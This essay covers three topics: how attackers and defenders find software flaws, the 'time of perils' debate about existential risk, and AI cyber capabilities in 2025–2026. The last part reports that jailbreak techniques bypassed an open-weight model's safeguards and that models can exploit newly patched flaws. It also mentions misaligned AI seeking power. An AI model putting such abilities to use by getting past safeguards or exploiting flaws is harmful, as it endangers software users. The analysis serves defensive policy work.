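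E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first factor is the number that attackers find, and the rest is the share that defenders miss. Now suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides put in equal effort, so that each finds any given flaw with probability p. The formula becomes 100p(1 − p). This simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows what happens as both sides improve:

| Chance of finding each flaw (p) | Only attackers know | Only defenders know | Both know | Nobody knows |
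|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 81 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 1 |

When attackers and defenders each find only a small share of the flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so more searching by both sides gives attackers more flaws to use. Once each side finds more than half, defenders have found most of what attackers find. Better tools, including AI systems that find flaws, raise the share each side finds, and whether that helps attackers or defenders depends on how large the share already was.

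The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defenders gain little by hunting for flaws, because an attacker is unlikely to have found the same ones. This is consistent with the top row of the table, where defenders know only one of the ten flaws attackers have found. A 2017 RAND study of zero days supported his argument, estimating that outsiders rediscover only about 6 percent of a secret stock of flaws each year.

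Automated tools may change this if they lead both sides to the same flaws. In 2014, for example, two teams independently found Heartbleed, a serious two-year-old flaw in widely used encryption software, within weeks of each other. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that more overlap of this kind favors defenders, but they consider the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

Even in the bottom row of the table, the attacker has nine secret flaws and needs only one. The expected number of secret flaws would fall below one only if each side found about 99 of the 100.

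### Slow repair and new flaws

The model also counts only flaws that defenders do not know about, but a known flaw remains dangerous until users install the repair. If users install half of the repairs, attackers have 100p(1 − p/2) usable flaws. That is 9.5 at p = 0.1, 37.5 at 0.5 and 49.5 at 0.9, so the number no longer declines at high p. Real attackers can have even more usable flaws, because they can learn about flaws from the published repairs.

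Repair is slow in practice. Verizon's 2024 data breach report found that organizations took about 55 days to repair half of the serious flaws on an official list of flaws that attackers were already exploiting. WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft published a repair for the flaw it used. Attackers have also become faster. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, found that they took an average of 63 days to exploit a newly published flaw in 2018 and 2019, but five days in 2023.

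Some delay is sensible. A hospital cannot restart its equipment whenever a repair arrives, and a bad repair can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Johansmeyer puts the cost at $1.7 billion.

Programmers also keep adding flaws. If each year's new software contains 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find 90 of them, attackers gain about nine that defenders have not found. The main public catalog of software flaws gained fewer than 2,000 entries in 2001 and about 40,000 in 2024. Much of the increase comes from more people looking for flaws and reporting them, so the growth doesn't show whether software has become worse. In Microsoft's anniversary collection, the researcher James Forshaw judges that exploitable flaws are harder to find than they were twenty years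 earlier, but that there are more places to look.

### Whether the danger ended

| | Self-spreading attack programs | State sabotage by computer |
|---|---|---|
| First working use | November 1988, on the Internet | By 2009, Stuxnet |
| First serious harm | 1999 or 2000, depending on the estimate | 2009 or 2010, at Natanz |
| Spread beyond the first holder | By October 1989 | August 2012 |
| First binding rule | 1986 in the United States | No dedicated treaty |
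| Lasting fall in harm | After 2004 for mass attacks, with a relapse in 2017 | None yet |

The best evidence that there was a dangerous interval and that it ended is Johansmeyer's list of 24 events between 1998 and 2024. Each event hit many victims and cost them at least $800 million in total, in 2025 dollars. The years up to 2004 account for 82 percent of the losses. The losses come to roughly $170 per Internet user in 2003 and $5 in 2017. Even if the 2003 figure is ten times too high, losses per user fell by about 70 percent between those years.

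The list has serious weaknesses, as Johansmeyer admits. Many of the estimates come from popular articles that give no method. For four of the largest early attacks (SoBig, MyDoom, Klez and Swen), he uses Mi2g's high figures or numbers close to them. Without those four, the early share drops to 59 percent. Some recent figures are probably too low. He uses $1.6 billion for the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which handles payments for much of American medicine, but its parent company later put its own costs from the attack that year at about $3 billion.

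Mass attacks declined as Microsoft and its customers were installing defenses, eighteen years after the United States passed its computer crime law. That timing fits "attackers before defenses" better than "late law". But attackers' aims were also changing. Vandals and show-offs wrote many of the early worms, whereas later criminals wanted money and often preferred to go unnoticed. The Conficker worm infected millions of computers from 2008 onward, but its makers did very little with them. Defenses had not stopped it from spreading, so the later calm was partly the attackers' choice.

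Johansmeyer's list also leaves out large losses from attacks on single victims, including much theft, spying and ransomware (programs that lock a victim's files until the victim pays). Chainalysis, a firm that tracks cryptocurrency, traced about $1.25 billion in ransom payments in 2023 and about $810 million in 2024. Payments are only part of the harm. In 2025 a London hospital trust confirmed that delays caused by a 2024 ransomware attack on a blood-testing company had contributed to a patient's death.

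The interval of frequent, very costly worms therefore seems to have mostly ended, but computer attacks as a whole are a lasting problem. Defenders keep the risk down only by continuing to find and repair flaws. Since 1988, most of that work has depended on the willingness of software makers and users. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 will require companies that sell digital products in Europe to do much of it, but its main requirements do not apply until December 2027.

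## The argument that humanity is in a time of perils, 1994 to 2025

Some scientists and philosophers think the risk of an existential catastrophe is unusually high now and will fall if humanity gets through the next few centuries. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such an interval the "time of perils" in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994).

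### From Sagan to Ord

Sagan came to the idea by imagining life evolving on many planets until some creatures discover science and gain the power to save or take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some of their civilizations agree on limits and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others die out. He had already used the phrase "technological adolescence" in the late 1970s, and Amodei later took it from the film of *Contact*. Sagan argued that a single message from another civilization would show that a species can survive this stage, because the senders had done so. Nobody has received such a message, so there is no evidence yet from other planets about humanity's chances.

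In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because the survivors of the smaller war could rebuild a civilization that might last for a very long time. He expected most people to disagree. In *On What Matters* (2011), he called the present "the hinge of history". He thought that if people acted wisely over the next few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could then spread through the galaxy.

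Toby Ord, a former student of Parfit's, estimates the danger in *The Precipice* (2020), relying on judgment rather than measurement. He dates the period from the first atomic test in July 1945 and puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. His estimates by cause are 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 for all natural causes together.

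If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have about a 16% chance of surviving a thousand years. Ord concludes that such a dangerous period cannot last long, because people will either reduce the risk or succumb to it. This is a good reason to expect the period to be short, but it doesn't show that the period will end well.

William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, has questioned whether the present is unusually influential. If humanity lasts for 10,000 centuries, a century picked at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the most influential. But we know more about this century than we would about one picked at random. It comes soon after people first became able to destroy themselves, and economic growth cannot continue at its recent pace for thousands of years. MacAskill's argument is a good reason to ask for strong evidence for the hypothesis, but it does not rule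 it out.

### Reasons to expect a fall

Sagan blamed the danger on people having become "powerful without becoming commensurately wise". Ord hopes that humanity as a whole can acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity, even if individual people change little. The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that neither writer explains why humanity should become wiser soon, or how greater wisdom could cut the risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

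Thorstad takes unity as an example. A government that cares only about its own citizens already has some reason to prevent a global catastrophe. If those citizens are 5% of humanity, a world government that cared about everyone would have at most twenty times as much reason. This probably understates the benefit of unity, because a shared government would also stop rivals from undoing one another's precautions. The nuclear record offers only a little hope that leaders will become wiser. Khrushchev became more cautious after 1962, but Indian and Pakistani leaders have taken greater military risks since 2016 than they did in 2002.

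Sagan also thought that "every surviving civilization is obliged to become spacefaring". Settling a second planet would help protect humanity from asteroids, since one is very unlikely to hit both planets in quick succession. But by Ord's figures, natural causes account for less than a thousandth of the total risk this century. As Thorstad points out, an AI that could take over the Earth could probably overpower a few colonists on Mars, and a group able to kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen might send it there too. Settlements around distant stars would be safer, but they are probably many centuries away.

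Other proposals depend on better defenses and more stable institutions. In 2022 *The discount rate is not zero* disputed Ord's expectation that the risk would fall to zero. Carl Shulman, who researches AI and existential risk, replied with a list of reasons to expect the risk to get close to zero within a few centuries. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, reproduces the list in its encyclopedia entry *Time of perils*.

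Shulman expects cheap sensors, barriers and sterilization to stop biological attacks. Advanced technology would let neutral countries survive a nuclear winter, and local production would help regions recover when trade broke down. Wealth would protect people from natural disasters, and space settlements would protect them from local ones. AI systems that do what people intend would block those that do not. Technology could also make policies extremely stable. For example, AI police could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

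Shulman thinks humanity is more than 50% likely to reach such a state. The biological defenses are the most convincing part of the list, because sensors and clean air would work against many pathogens at once and do not require anyone to become wiser. The last two items are more speculative, because they depend on people first learning to control very capable AI.

### The vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives a reason to think the danger might not fall by itself. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have mostly drawn inventions that are useful or that do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilization that discovers it, unless its controls are much stronger than today's. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot reliably forget a discovery.

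His main example is an imaginary world in which anyone can make a nuclear weapon from ordinary materials. Real bombs need material that is hard to make, but physicists could not have known this before they did the research. If one person in ten million were willing to use such a bomb, the world would have about 800 potential attackers. Making the average person wiser would not help much, since a few attackers could do most of the damage.

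Bostrom argues that a world with such a technology would need policing good enough to stop almost every attacker, and a global authority able to stop states from behaving dangerously. He describes a system in which everyone wears a device that continuously records them while computers check for signs of an attack. He does not recommend building it now, and he acknowledges that a government could use it to make a tyranny permanent, which could itself be an existential catastrophe.

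The vulnerable world hypothesis differs from the claim that extinction is likely. Bostrom counts a disaster as devastating if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, a loss humanity could survive. He also treats the hypothesis as an open question. Shulman's AI police are close to the kind of control that Bostrom thinks a vulnerable world would need. In both accounts, some dangerous knowledge remains, and the risk stays low only as long as the controls work.

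### Thorstad's model

The time of perils also affects how much it is worth to reduce the risk now. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extended a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to answer this question. Suppose every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

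v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one, but if the risk is 0.1%, it is worth almost a thousand.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f but leave later risks unchanged. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore

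fr × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out because, when it is higher, a 1% cut removes more risk but protects a future that is shorter on average. With r = 20% and f = 1%, the gain is 0.01v, the value of one year.

The result is very different if the danger is temporary. Let N be the number of dangerous centuries and s the risk per century after that. The gain becomes

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

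The part before the plus sign is the benefit during the dangerous centuries, which is never more than fv. The rest is the improved chance of reaching the safe period, multiplied by the value of that period. For the same 1% cut in a 20% risk, the gains are:

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.16v | 0.09v | 0.01v |
| 0.1% | 1.6v | 0.8v | 0.04v |
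| 0.01% | 16v | 8.2v | 0.3v |

If the risk falls to 0.01% after two centuries, the gain is about 16v, or 1,600 times the gain if the risk never falls. If the fall takes twenty centuries, the gain is about 0.3v, because humanity has only about a 1% chance of lasting that long. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend a lot on surviving, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the days that remain.

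A small cut in this century's risk therefore has astronomical value only if the dangerous period is short and the risk falls steeply afterward. Thorstad concludes, more surprisingly, that people who think the risk is very high have a weaker case for reducing it than they suppose, unless they also expect it to fall soon. They usually attribute the risk to powerful technology, but future technology will probably be even more powerful.

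Other changes to the model make less difference at high levels of risk. If each century is worth more than the last, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, the 1% cut gains 0.05v. Cutting the risk by 1% in every future century also gains about 0.05v.

These numbers look small mainly in comparison with the enormous possible future in the model. Cutting a 20% risk by 1% lowers it by 0.2 percentage points, which would save 16 million lives on average in a population of about 8 billion, without counting future generations. Thorstad accepts that some precautions may be worthwhile for the sake of people alive today, but he argues against giving existential risk overwhelming priority over problems such as poverty.

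### Whether a small chance is enough

In 2022 Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false", and his later paper found the arguments for it inconclusive. Richard Yetter Chappell, another philosopher, replies that it does not have to be probable. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to the version in which the risk falls to 0.01% after two centuries, and a 99% chance to the risk staying at 20%. The average gain from the 1% cut is then

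0.01 × 16v + 0.99 × 0.01v ≈ 0.17v

This is seventeen times the gain if the risk never falls.

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, answers that giving the hypothesis even a 1% chance needs an argument. The version that produces very large values requires the risk to be 10–20% this century, fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 or 100,000 within a few centuries, and then stay low for a million years or more without exception. He sees no obvious reason to start at 1% instead of 1 in 100,000 or less. People can also invent any number of scenarios with enormous stakes, such as a "time of carols" in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever, and nobody thinks those deserve a 1% chance.

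Chappell responded in the comments that the carols are far less believable than a time of perils, and that 1% was only an illustration of how expected value works. He is right that an uncertain or even unlikely hypothesis can still be relevant, but Thorstad is right that someone has to justify the number. In the example, a two-century danger followed by a steep fall in risk adds less than the ordinary 0.01v only if its probability is below about 1 in 1,600. Assigning it a probability that low would be a very confident prediction about a future nobody understands well.

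Rendall (2024), in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, draws on the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to be nearly certain either that humans will survive for a billion years or that they won't. Rendall adds that even a constant risk might be much lower than Thorstad's example assumes. The economist Nicholas Stern used a risk of 0.1% a year, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks was at least ten times too high.

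Uncertainty of this kind raises the value of removing a fixed amount of risk. In Thorstad's model, removing 0.1 percentage points of risk this century gains about 0.01v at Stern's rate and 0.1v at a tenth of that rate. Someone who finds the two rates equally plausible should expect to gain about 0.055v, more than half the higher figure. The lower rate contributes more to this average because it allows a much longer future.

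Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, and would almost certainly not have survived that long at a risk of 20% per century. If the risk is that high now, it must have risen recently. It might stay high, but if much of it is a transition risk, a steep fall after the transition would not be surprising.

A 2023 report by Rethink Priorities, a research organization, examines a version of the hypothesis in which AI causes most of the danger and safe AI later ends it. The report lists 18 premises that this version may need, including that misaligned AI will seek power, that aligned AI can solve the other existential risks, and that the future will be good on balance. According to the report, it is reasonable to give this version a low probability, possibly below 1%.

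If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be about 15%. At 80% each, it would be about 2%. But Rethink Priorities says some premises may be unnecessary, and several are likely to be true or false together, so multiplying the probabilities probably gives too low an answer. The calculation also leaves out other ways for the danger to end, such as better defenses against disease.

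### Richer societies and safety

Economists have a more precise reason to expect the risk to fall. In 2020 Aschenbrenner published a model in which existential risk rises and then falls as a society gets richer, and later developed it with Trammell. The model borrows from work on pollution, which can increase as a poor country industrializes and decrease once people are rich enough to value clean air more than extra goods. Economists call this pattern an environmental Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets.

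In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that better technology always makes the world more dangerous if nobody takes precautions. Society can reduce the danger by giving up some consumption, for example by banning a risky product or paying for pandemic detection. If A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep, then

consumption = Ax

yearly risk = kA^α x^β

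Here k, α and β are positive constants. An imaginary planner chooses x at each moment to make people as well off as possible over time, while giving less weight to the distant future.

At first people are poor and value extra consumption highly, so the planner gives up none of it for safety, and the risk rises with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and the future they could lose becomes better. Eventually the planner starts giving up consumption for safety, and the risk falls.

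The model requires β to be greater than α, meaning that people can reduce the risk by holding consumption steady and devoting all further growth to safety. It also requires the value of extra consumption to fall quickly enough as people get richer, at a rate measured by the constant γ. At γ = 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them. At γ = 1.5, doubling it reduces that value to about 35% of what it was.

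Humanity can survive indefinitely in the model only if γ is above 1. Giving up 1% of consumption then matters less and less as people get richer, while the value of civilization approaches a ceiling, so the planner keeps spending on safety and the risk falls toward zero. If γ is exactly 1, the risk falls too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe. If γ is below 1, the risk settles at a constant level above zero. The paper's illustration uses a γ of 1.5, in line with common economic estimates.

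The assumption about γ is essential. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) gives each unit of services the same value no matter how much people already have, so growth does not make safety more valuable relative to consumption.

In the illustration, technology improves by 2% a year from 1949, and the risk at first grows at the same rate. The risk is about 0.1% a year today and peaks around 2049. The constants were chosen to put the peak near that date and make the graph clear, so the illustration is not a forecast. In the long run the risk falls by only 0.4% a year. At that rate, a two-thousandfold fall, like the one from 20% to 0.01% in Thorstad's example, would take about 1,900 years.

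Even so, humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival from today in this illustration. The risk peaks a little below Thorstad's 20% per century and then keeps falling, whereas Thorstad's drops once and then stays the same. A gradual fall can therefore be enough for a good chance of long-term survival if the risk was never extremely high.

The sacrifices, however, would be enormous. In the long run, the share of possible consumption that people keep would fall by 1.2% a year. After two centuries at that rate, they would consume about 9% of what their technology could provide, though they would still be richer than before. By comparison, Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly one dollar in every million of its income. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the effort because it omits the cost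 of regulation and precautions that people take for other reasons.

One of Thorstad's objections to the 2020 version was that it treated consumption as the source of danger, while people who worry about existential risk mostly blame technology. The 2024 version largely answers this by making risk depend directly on technology. Thorstad also warned that safety research can create new dangers. Sagan had given an example in *Pale Blue Dot*, where he noted that a country able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one toward it.

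Thorstad's most serious objection is that real governments do not behave like the planner. Every country benefits when another pays to reduce a global risk, so each has a reason to let others pay. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the risk from falling. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can weaken or reverse their result about faster growth, although they think the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting.

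Some evidence suggests that richer societies put more weight on safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points to the rising share of spending that goes to health care and the growth of research on alternative energy. Health care mostly protects the people who buy it and their families, though, so pollution is a better comparison. American emissions of sulfur dioxide, which harm people fairly close to the source, have fallen by more than 90% since 1970. But world emissions of carbon dioxide, which affect every country, reached a record in 2024.

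A participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's work, objected that governments may buy dangerous weapons to avoid conquest, however rich their people are. The Cold War supports this objection. The United States and the Soviet Union both became much richer between 1950 and 1986, while the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 to 70,000. Much of the later reduction came in the 1990s, when Russia was getting poorer.

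## Artificial intelligence and the gap between first and wide access, 2025 to 2026

Toby Ord attributes more than half of the existential risk he expects this century to AI. The most measurable danger from AI in 2026 was narrower and involved models that could break into computers. Less than five months after a leading company built one, anyone could download a model that was nearly as good. The harm depends partly on what defenders do before such models become widely available.

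### Rising and falling costs

The best AI model costs more to build each year because developers improve their models largely by using more computing power, and only a few companies can afford to keep up. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that capital spending by the largest cloud computing companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

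However, matching a fixed level of ability gets cheaper over time. Later developers have better chips and training methods, can read published research and can often train on a stronger model's answers. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on an index of general ability. Kimi K2.5, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in January 2026, scores 148 and took less than a tenth as much computing to train. The computing figure for GPT-5 is a rough estimate, but it would have to be more than ten times too high to remove the difference.

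Running a model of a given ability also gets cheaper. The British government's AI Security Institute tested models on short computer security tasks. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model of similar skill that came out five months later. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

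A little arithmetic shows what falling training costs mean for control. Suppose the first model with some ability costs C to build, and the cost of matching it falls by a factor of k each year. A group with a budget of B can then build its own after

t = ln(C/B) / ln k

years. In an invented example, the first model costs $1 billion and the cost falls to a third each year. A group with $10 million has to wait about four years, and a group with $1 million about six. If the cost falls to a tenth each year, they wait two years and three.

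Open-weight models can make the wait much shorter, because a company that can afford the training releases the result to everyone else. Wide access then begins when the first developer is both able and willing to release such a model, even if would-be attackers could never afford to train one. The developer cannot take the model back, and users can remove its safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor them. They still need suitable hardware, though they can rent it. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German article about a large Chinese open-weight model, gives a minimum of 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has.

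### How far behind open models are

The latest measurement is from December 3, 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared each leading open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to match its score. People can use a closed model only through a service that its developer controls. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had reached a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

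Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so estimates from different months can differ even if nothing fundamental has changed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) similarly describes a gap that "resets every release cycle".

In July 2026, AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months for cyberattacks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry used a security version of Epoch AI's index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

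| Source | Ability | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | General | December 3, 2026 | 3 months, or 6 for American models |
| AISI | Computer attacks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Computer attacks | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Some of these figures may be too low, because developers can prepare their models for well-known public tests. The LessWrong forum post *how far behind are open models* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Companies also have unreleased models, so an ability may have first appeared earlier than is publicly known. On the other hand, AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

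The lag also differs between abilities. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, as good overall as a closed model from December but as good at cyberattacks as one from February. For Kimi K3, the lag was longer for attacks. Raschka puts it 95 days behind in general ability, but UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest closed models at attacks. A cautious defender would plan for the shorter estimates, about four months.

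### Nonproliferation or adaptation

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They wanted governments to keep terrorists and other malicious groups from ever getting AI that could help them cause a catastrophe. Governments would track advanced chips, companies would protect model weights from theft, and technical safeguards would make models less likely to help with attacks. For great powers, the plan relies on deterrence. Any state that tried to dominate the others with AI would expect them to sabotage its project.

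Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, answered them in 2025. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, agrees that AI could make terrible attacks easier and that society is not ready. Her objection is that governments cannot keep a fixed level of ability scarce for long. Controls on chips can limit who builds the most advanced models, since that may take hundreds of thousands of chips. But the ability to help a novice attack a power grid stays equally dangerous while the cost of obtaining it falls. A government that wanted to contain it would have to watch more people and machines every year, and would succeed less and less. (The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has not fallen like this.)

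Toner proposes using the "adaptation buffer", the period between when people see a dangerous ability coming and when it becomes widely available, to prepare. Power and water companies could improve their security with government help, and software firms could build the best models into defensive products. For biological threats, she suggests screening DNA orders, monitoring disease, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens.

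Companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases for months or years, which Toner accepts as a limited kind of nonproliferation. Researchers can also lengthen it by recognizing a dangerous ability earlier, for example by testing how much a model helps people with biological work. If an open version appears five months after the first model, and researchers see the ability coming six months before that first model exists, defenders have eleven months to prepare instead of five.

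Toner doubts that this will always be enough. A new technique might suddenly make already-downloaded models much better at hacking. Power companies might be very hard to reform, or several threats might arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. She also limits the argument to misuse by people. Societies have long experience with people misusing dangerous tools, but none with machines more capable than their makers.

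Toner has the stronger argument about permanent control, because the lag is only three to seven months. Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that the lag is short partly because companies choose to publish their weights, and that an agreement between the United States and China might stop the most dangerous releases. Such an agreement would delay wide access, but as training gets cheaper, companies in other countries would eventually build similar systems. The case for strict controls is stronger in biology, because a few months are not enough to develop and stockpile new vaccines. The two sides also disagree less than they appear to, since, as Toner notes, many people who call for nonproliferation want only a delay of a year or two.

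### Whether slow adoption gives people time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are less worried about speed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt them. The last step is slow because organizations have to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their factories first. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and other places where mistakes can do serious harm to adopt AI slowly too, which would leave time to notice problems and respond. Like Toner, they prefer stronger defenses to long-term limits on access.

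Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, with about as much context as a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that no model reliably met Epoch AI's standards. The best closed models did well at coding and data analysis but poorly at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. A model can therefore do very well on tests and still be a poor replacement for a worker.

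Adoption has been much faster inside the AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). If AI speeds up AI development, society may have to adapt to new abilities before it has finished adapting to the last ones.

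Slow adoption is also less comforting when the users are criminals. A hospital needs a reliable tool, trained staff and approval from several people before it changes its software, while an attacker needs none of these and can profit from a method that usually fails. The slow organizations are mostly the ones that have to install security fixes. The release of Claude Mythos Preview directly tested how quickly they could install them.

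### Claude Mythos Preview

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Dario Amodei dismissed stopping AI or even slowing it substantially, arguing that other companies and authoritarian states would continue if one company or the democracies stopped. He hoped instead that limits on chip exports to China would give democracies some room to build AI more carefully. Less than three months later, his company had a model it was unwilling to release to everyone.

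Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic employees with no security training asked it one evening to look for a serious flaw and had a working attack by morning. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, while the company's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts.

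The model's security skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically for it. Only a month earlier, Anthropic's researchers had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. This is a problem for Toner's second way of lengthening the buffer, because if even the developer does not expect an ability a month in advance, the buffer starts at about the time the model appears.

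Anthropic gave the model first to selected companies and open-source programmers through Project Glasswing, so they could fix important software before attackers had anything similar. Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, as happened with fuzzing, but warned that "the transitional period may be tumultuous regardless". At the time, programmers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found.

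OpenAI caught up within weeks, releasing GPT-5.5 on April 23, sixteen days after Anthropic's announcement. AISI counts both models among the largest jumps in attack ability it has seen. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI's specialized GPT-5.5-Cyber was beating the newer Claude Mythos 5 on key tests. These were closed models, though, so their makers could still watch for misuse and block users.

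The open-weight model took longer. On August 14 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company wanted two weeks to strengthen its safeguards and meanwhile gave access only to selected security partners. Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws, but KIberblick reported that the company was surprised by how quickly the model's attack skills grew. Z.ai published the weights on August 28, 143 days after the Mythos announcement.

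GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch AI's security index, slightly below Mythos Preview (165) and GPT-5.5 (162), and it is better at finding flaws than at turning them into attacks. But in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) concluded in September that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never got past those of the protected Claude models.

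Anthropic has a commercial reason to make a Chinese competitor look dangerous, but CAISI independently found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at computer attacks. Z.ai presented the release as a challenge to Anthropic's restricted access. According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source programmers should have advanced defensive tools too. That is a fair point, since much of the world's software depends on people whom a program like Glasswing may never reach.

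### How much people repaired

The head start was useful for finding flaws. By October, Project Glasswing had verified at least 129,000, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Repairs were much slower. In November, the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws it has reported. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

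The count of repairs is probably too low. VulnCheck also traced 442 entries in the main public catalog of software flaws to Anthropic, and such entries often appear once a repair is ready. The larger Glasswing total presumably includes flaws that companies found in their own products, and outsiders cannot easily see which of these were fixed. Even if the real number of repairs were ten times higher, most of the reported flaws would still have been open more than two months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

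Checking and fixing flaws had become slower than finding them. A programmer who receives a report has to confirm the flaw is real, write a fix and make sure the fix breaks nothing else. Many open-source programmers are volunteers. In April Anthropic paid experts to check every report before sending it, but warned that it might have to relax this rule. VulnCheck says a newer scanning service leaves more of the checking to the programmers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received from the service.

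After developers publish a repair, users still have to install it. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox repairs into working attacks before the repaired version reached users. Defenders now have less time to distribute a published repair than the 2023 average of five days suggests.

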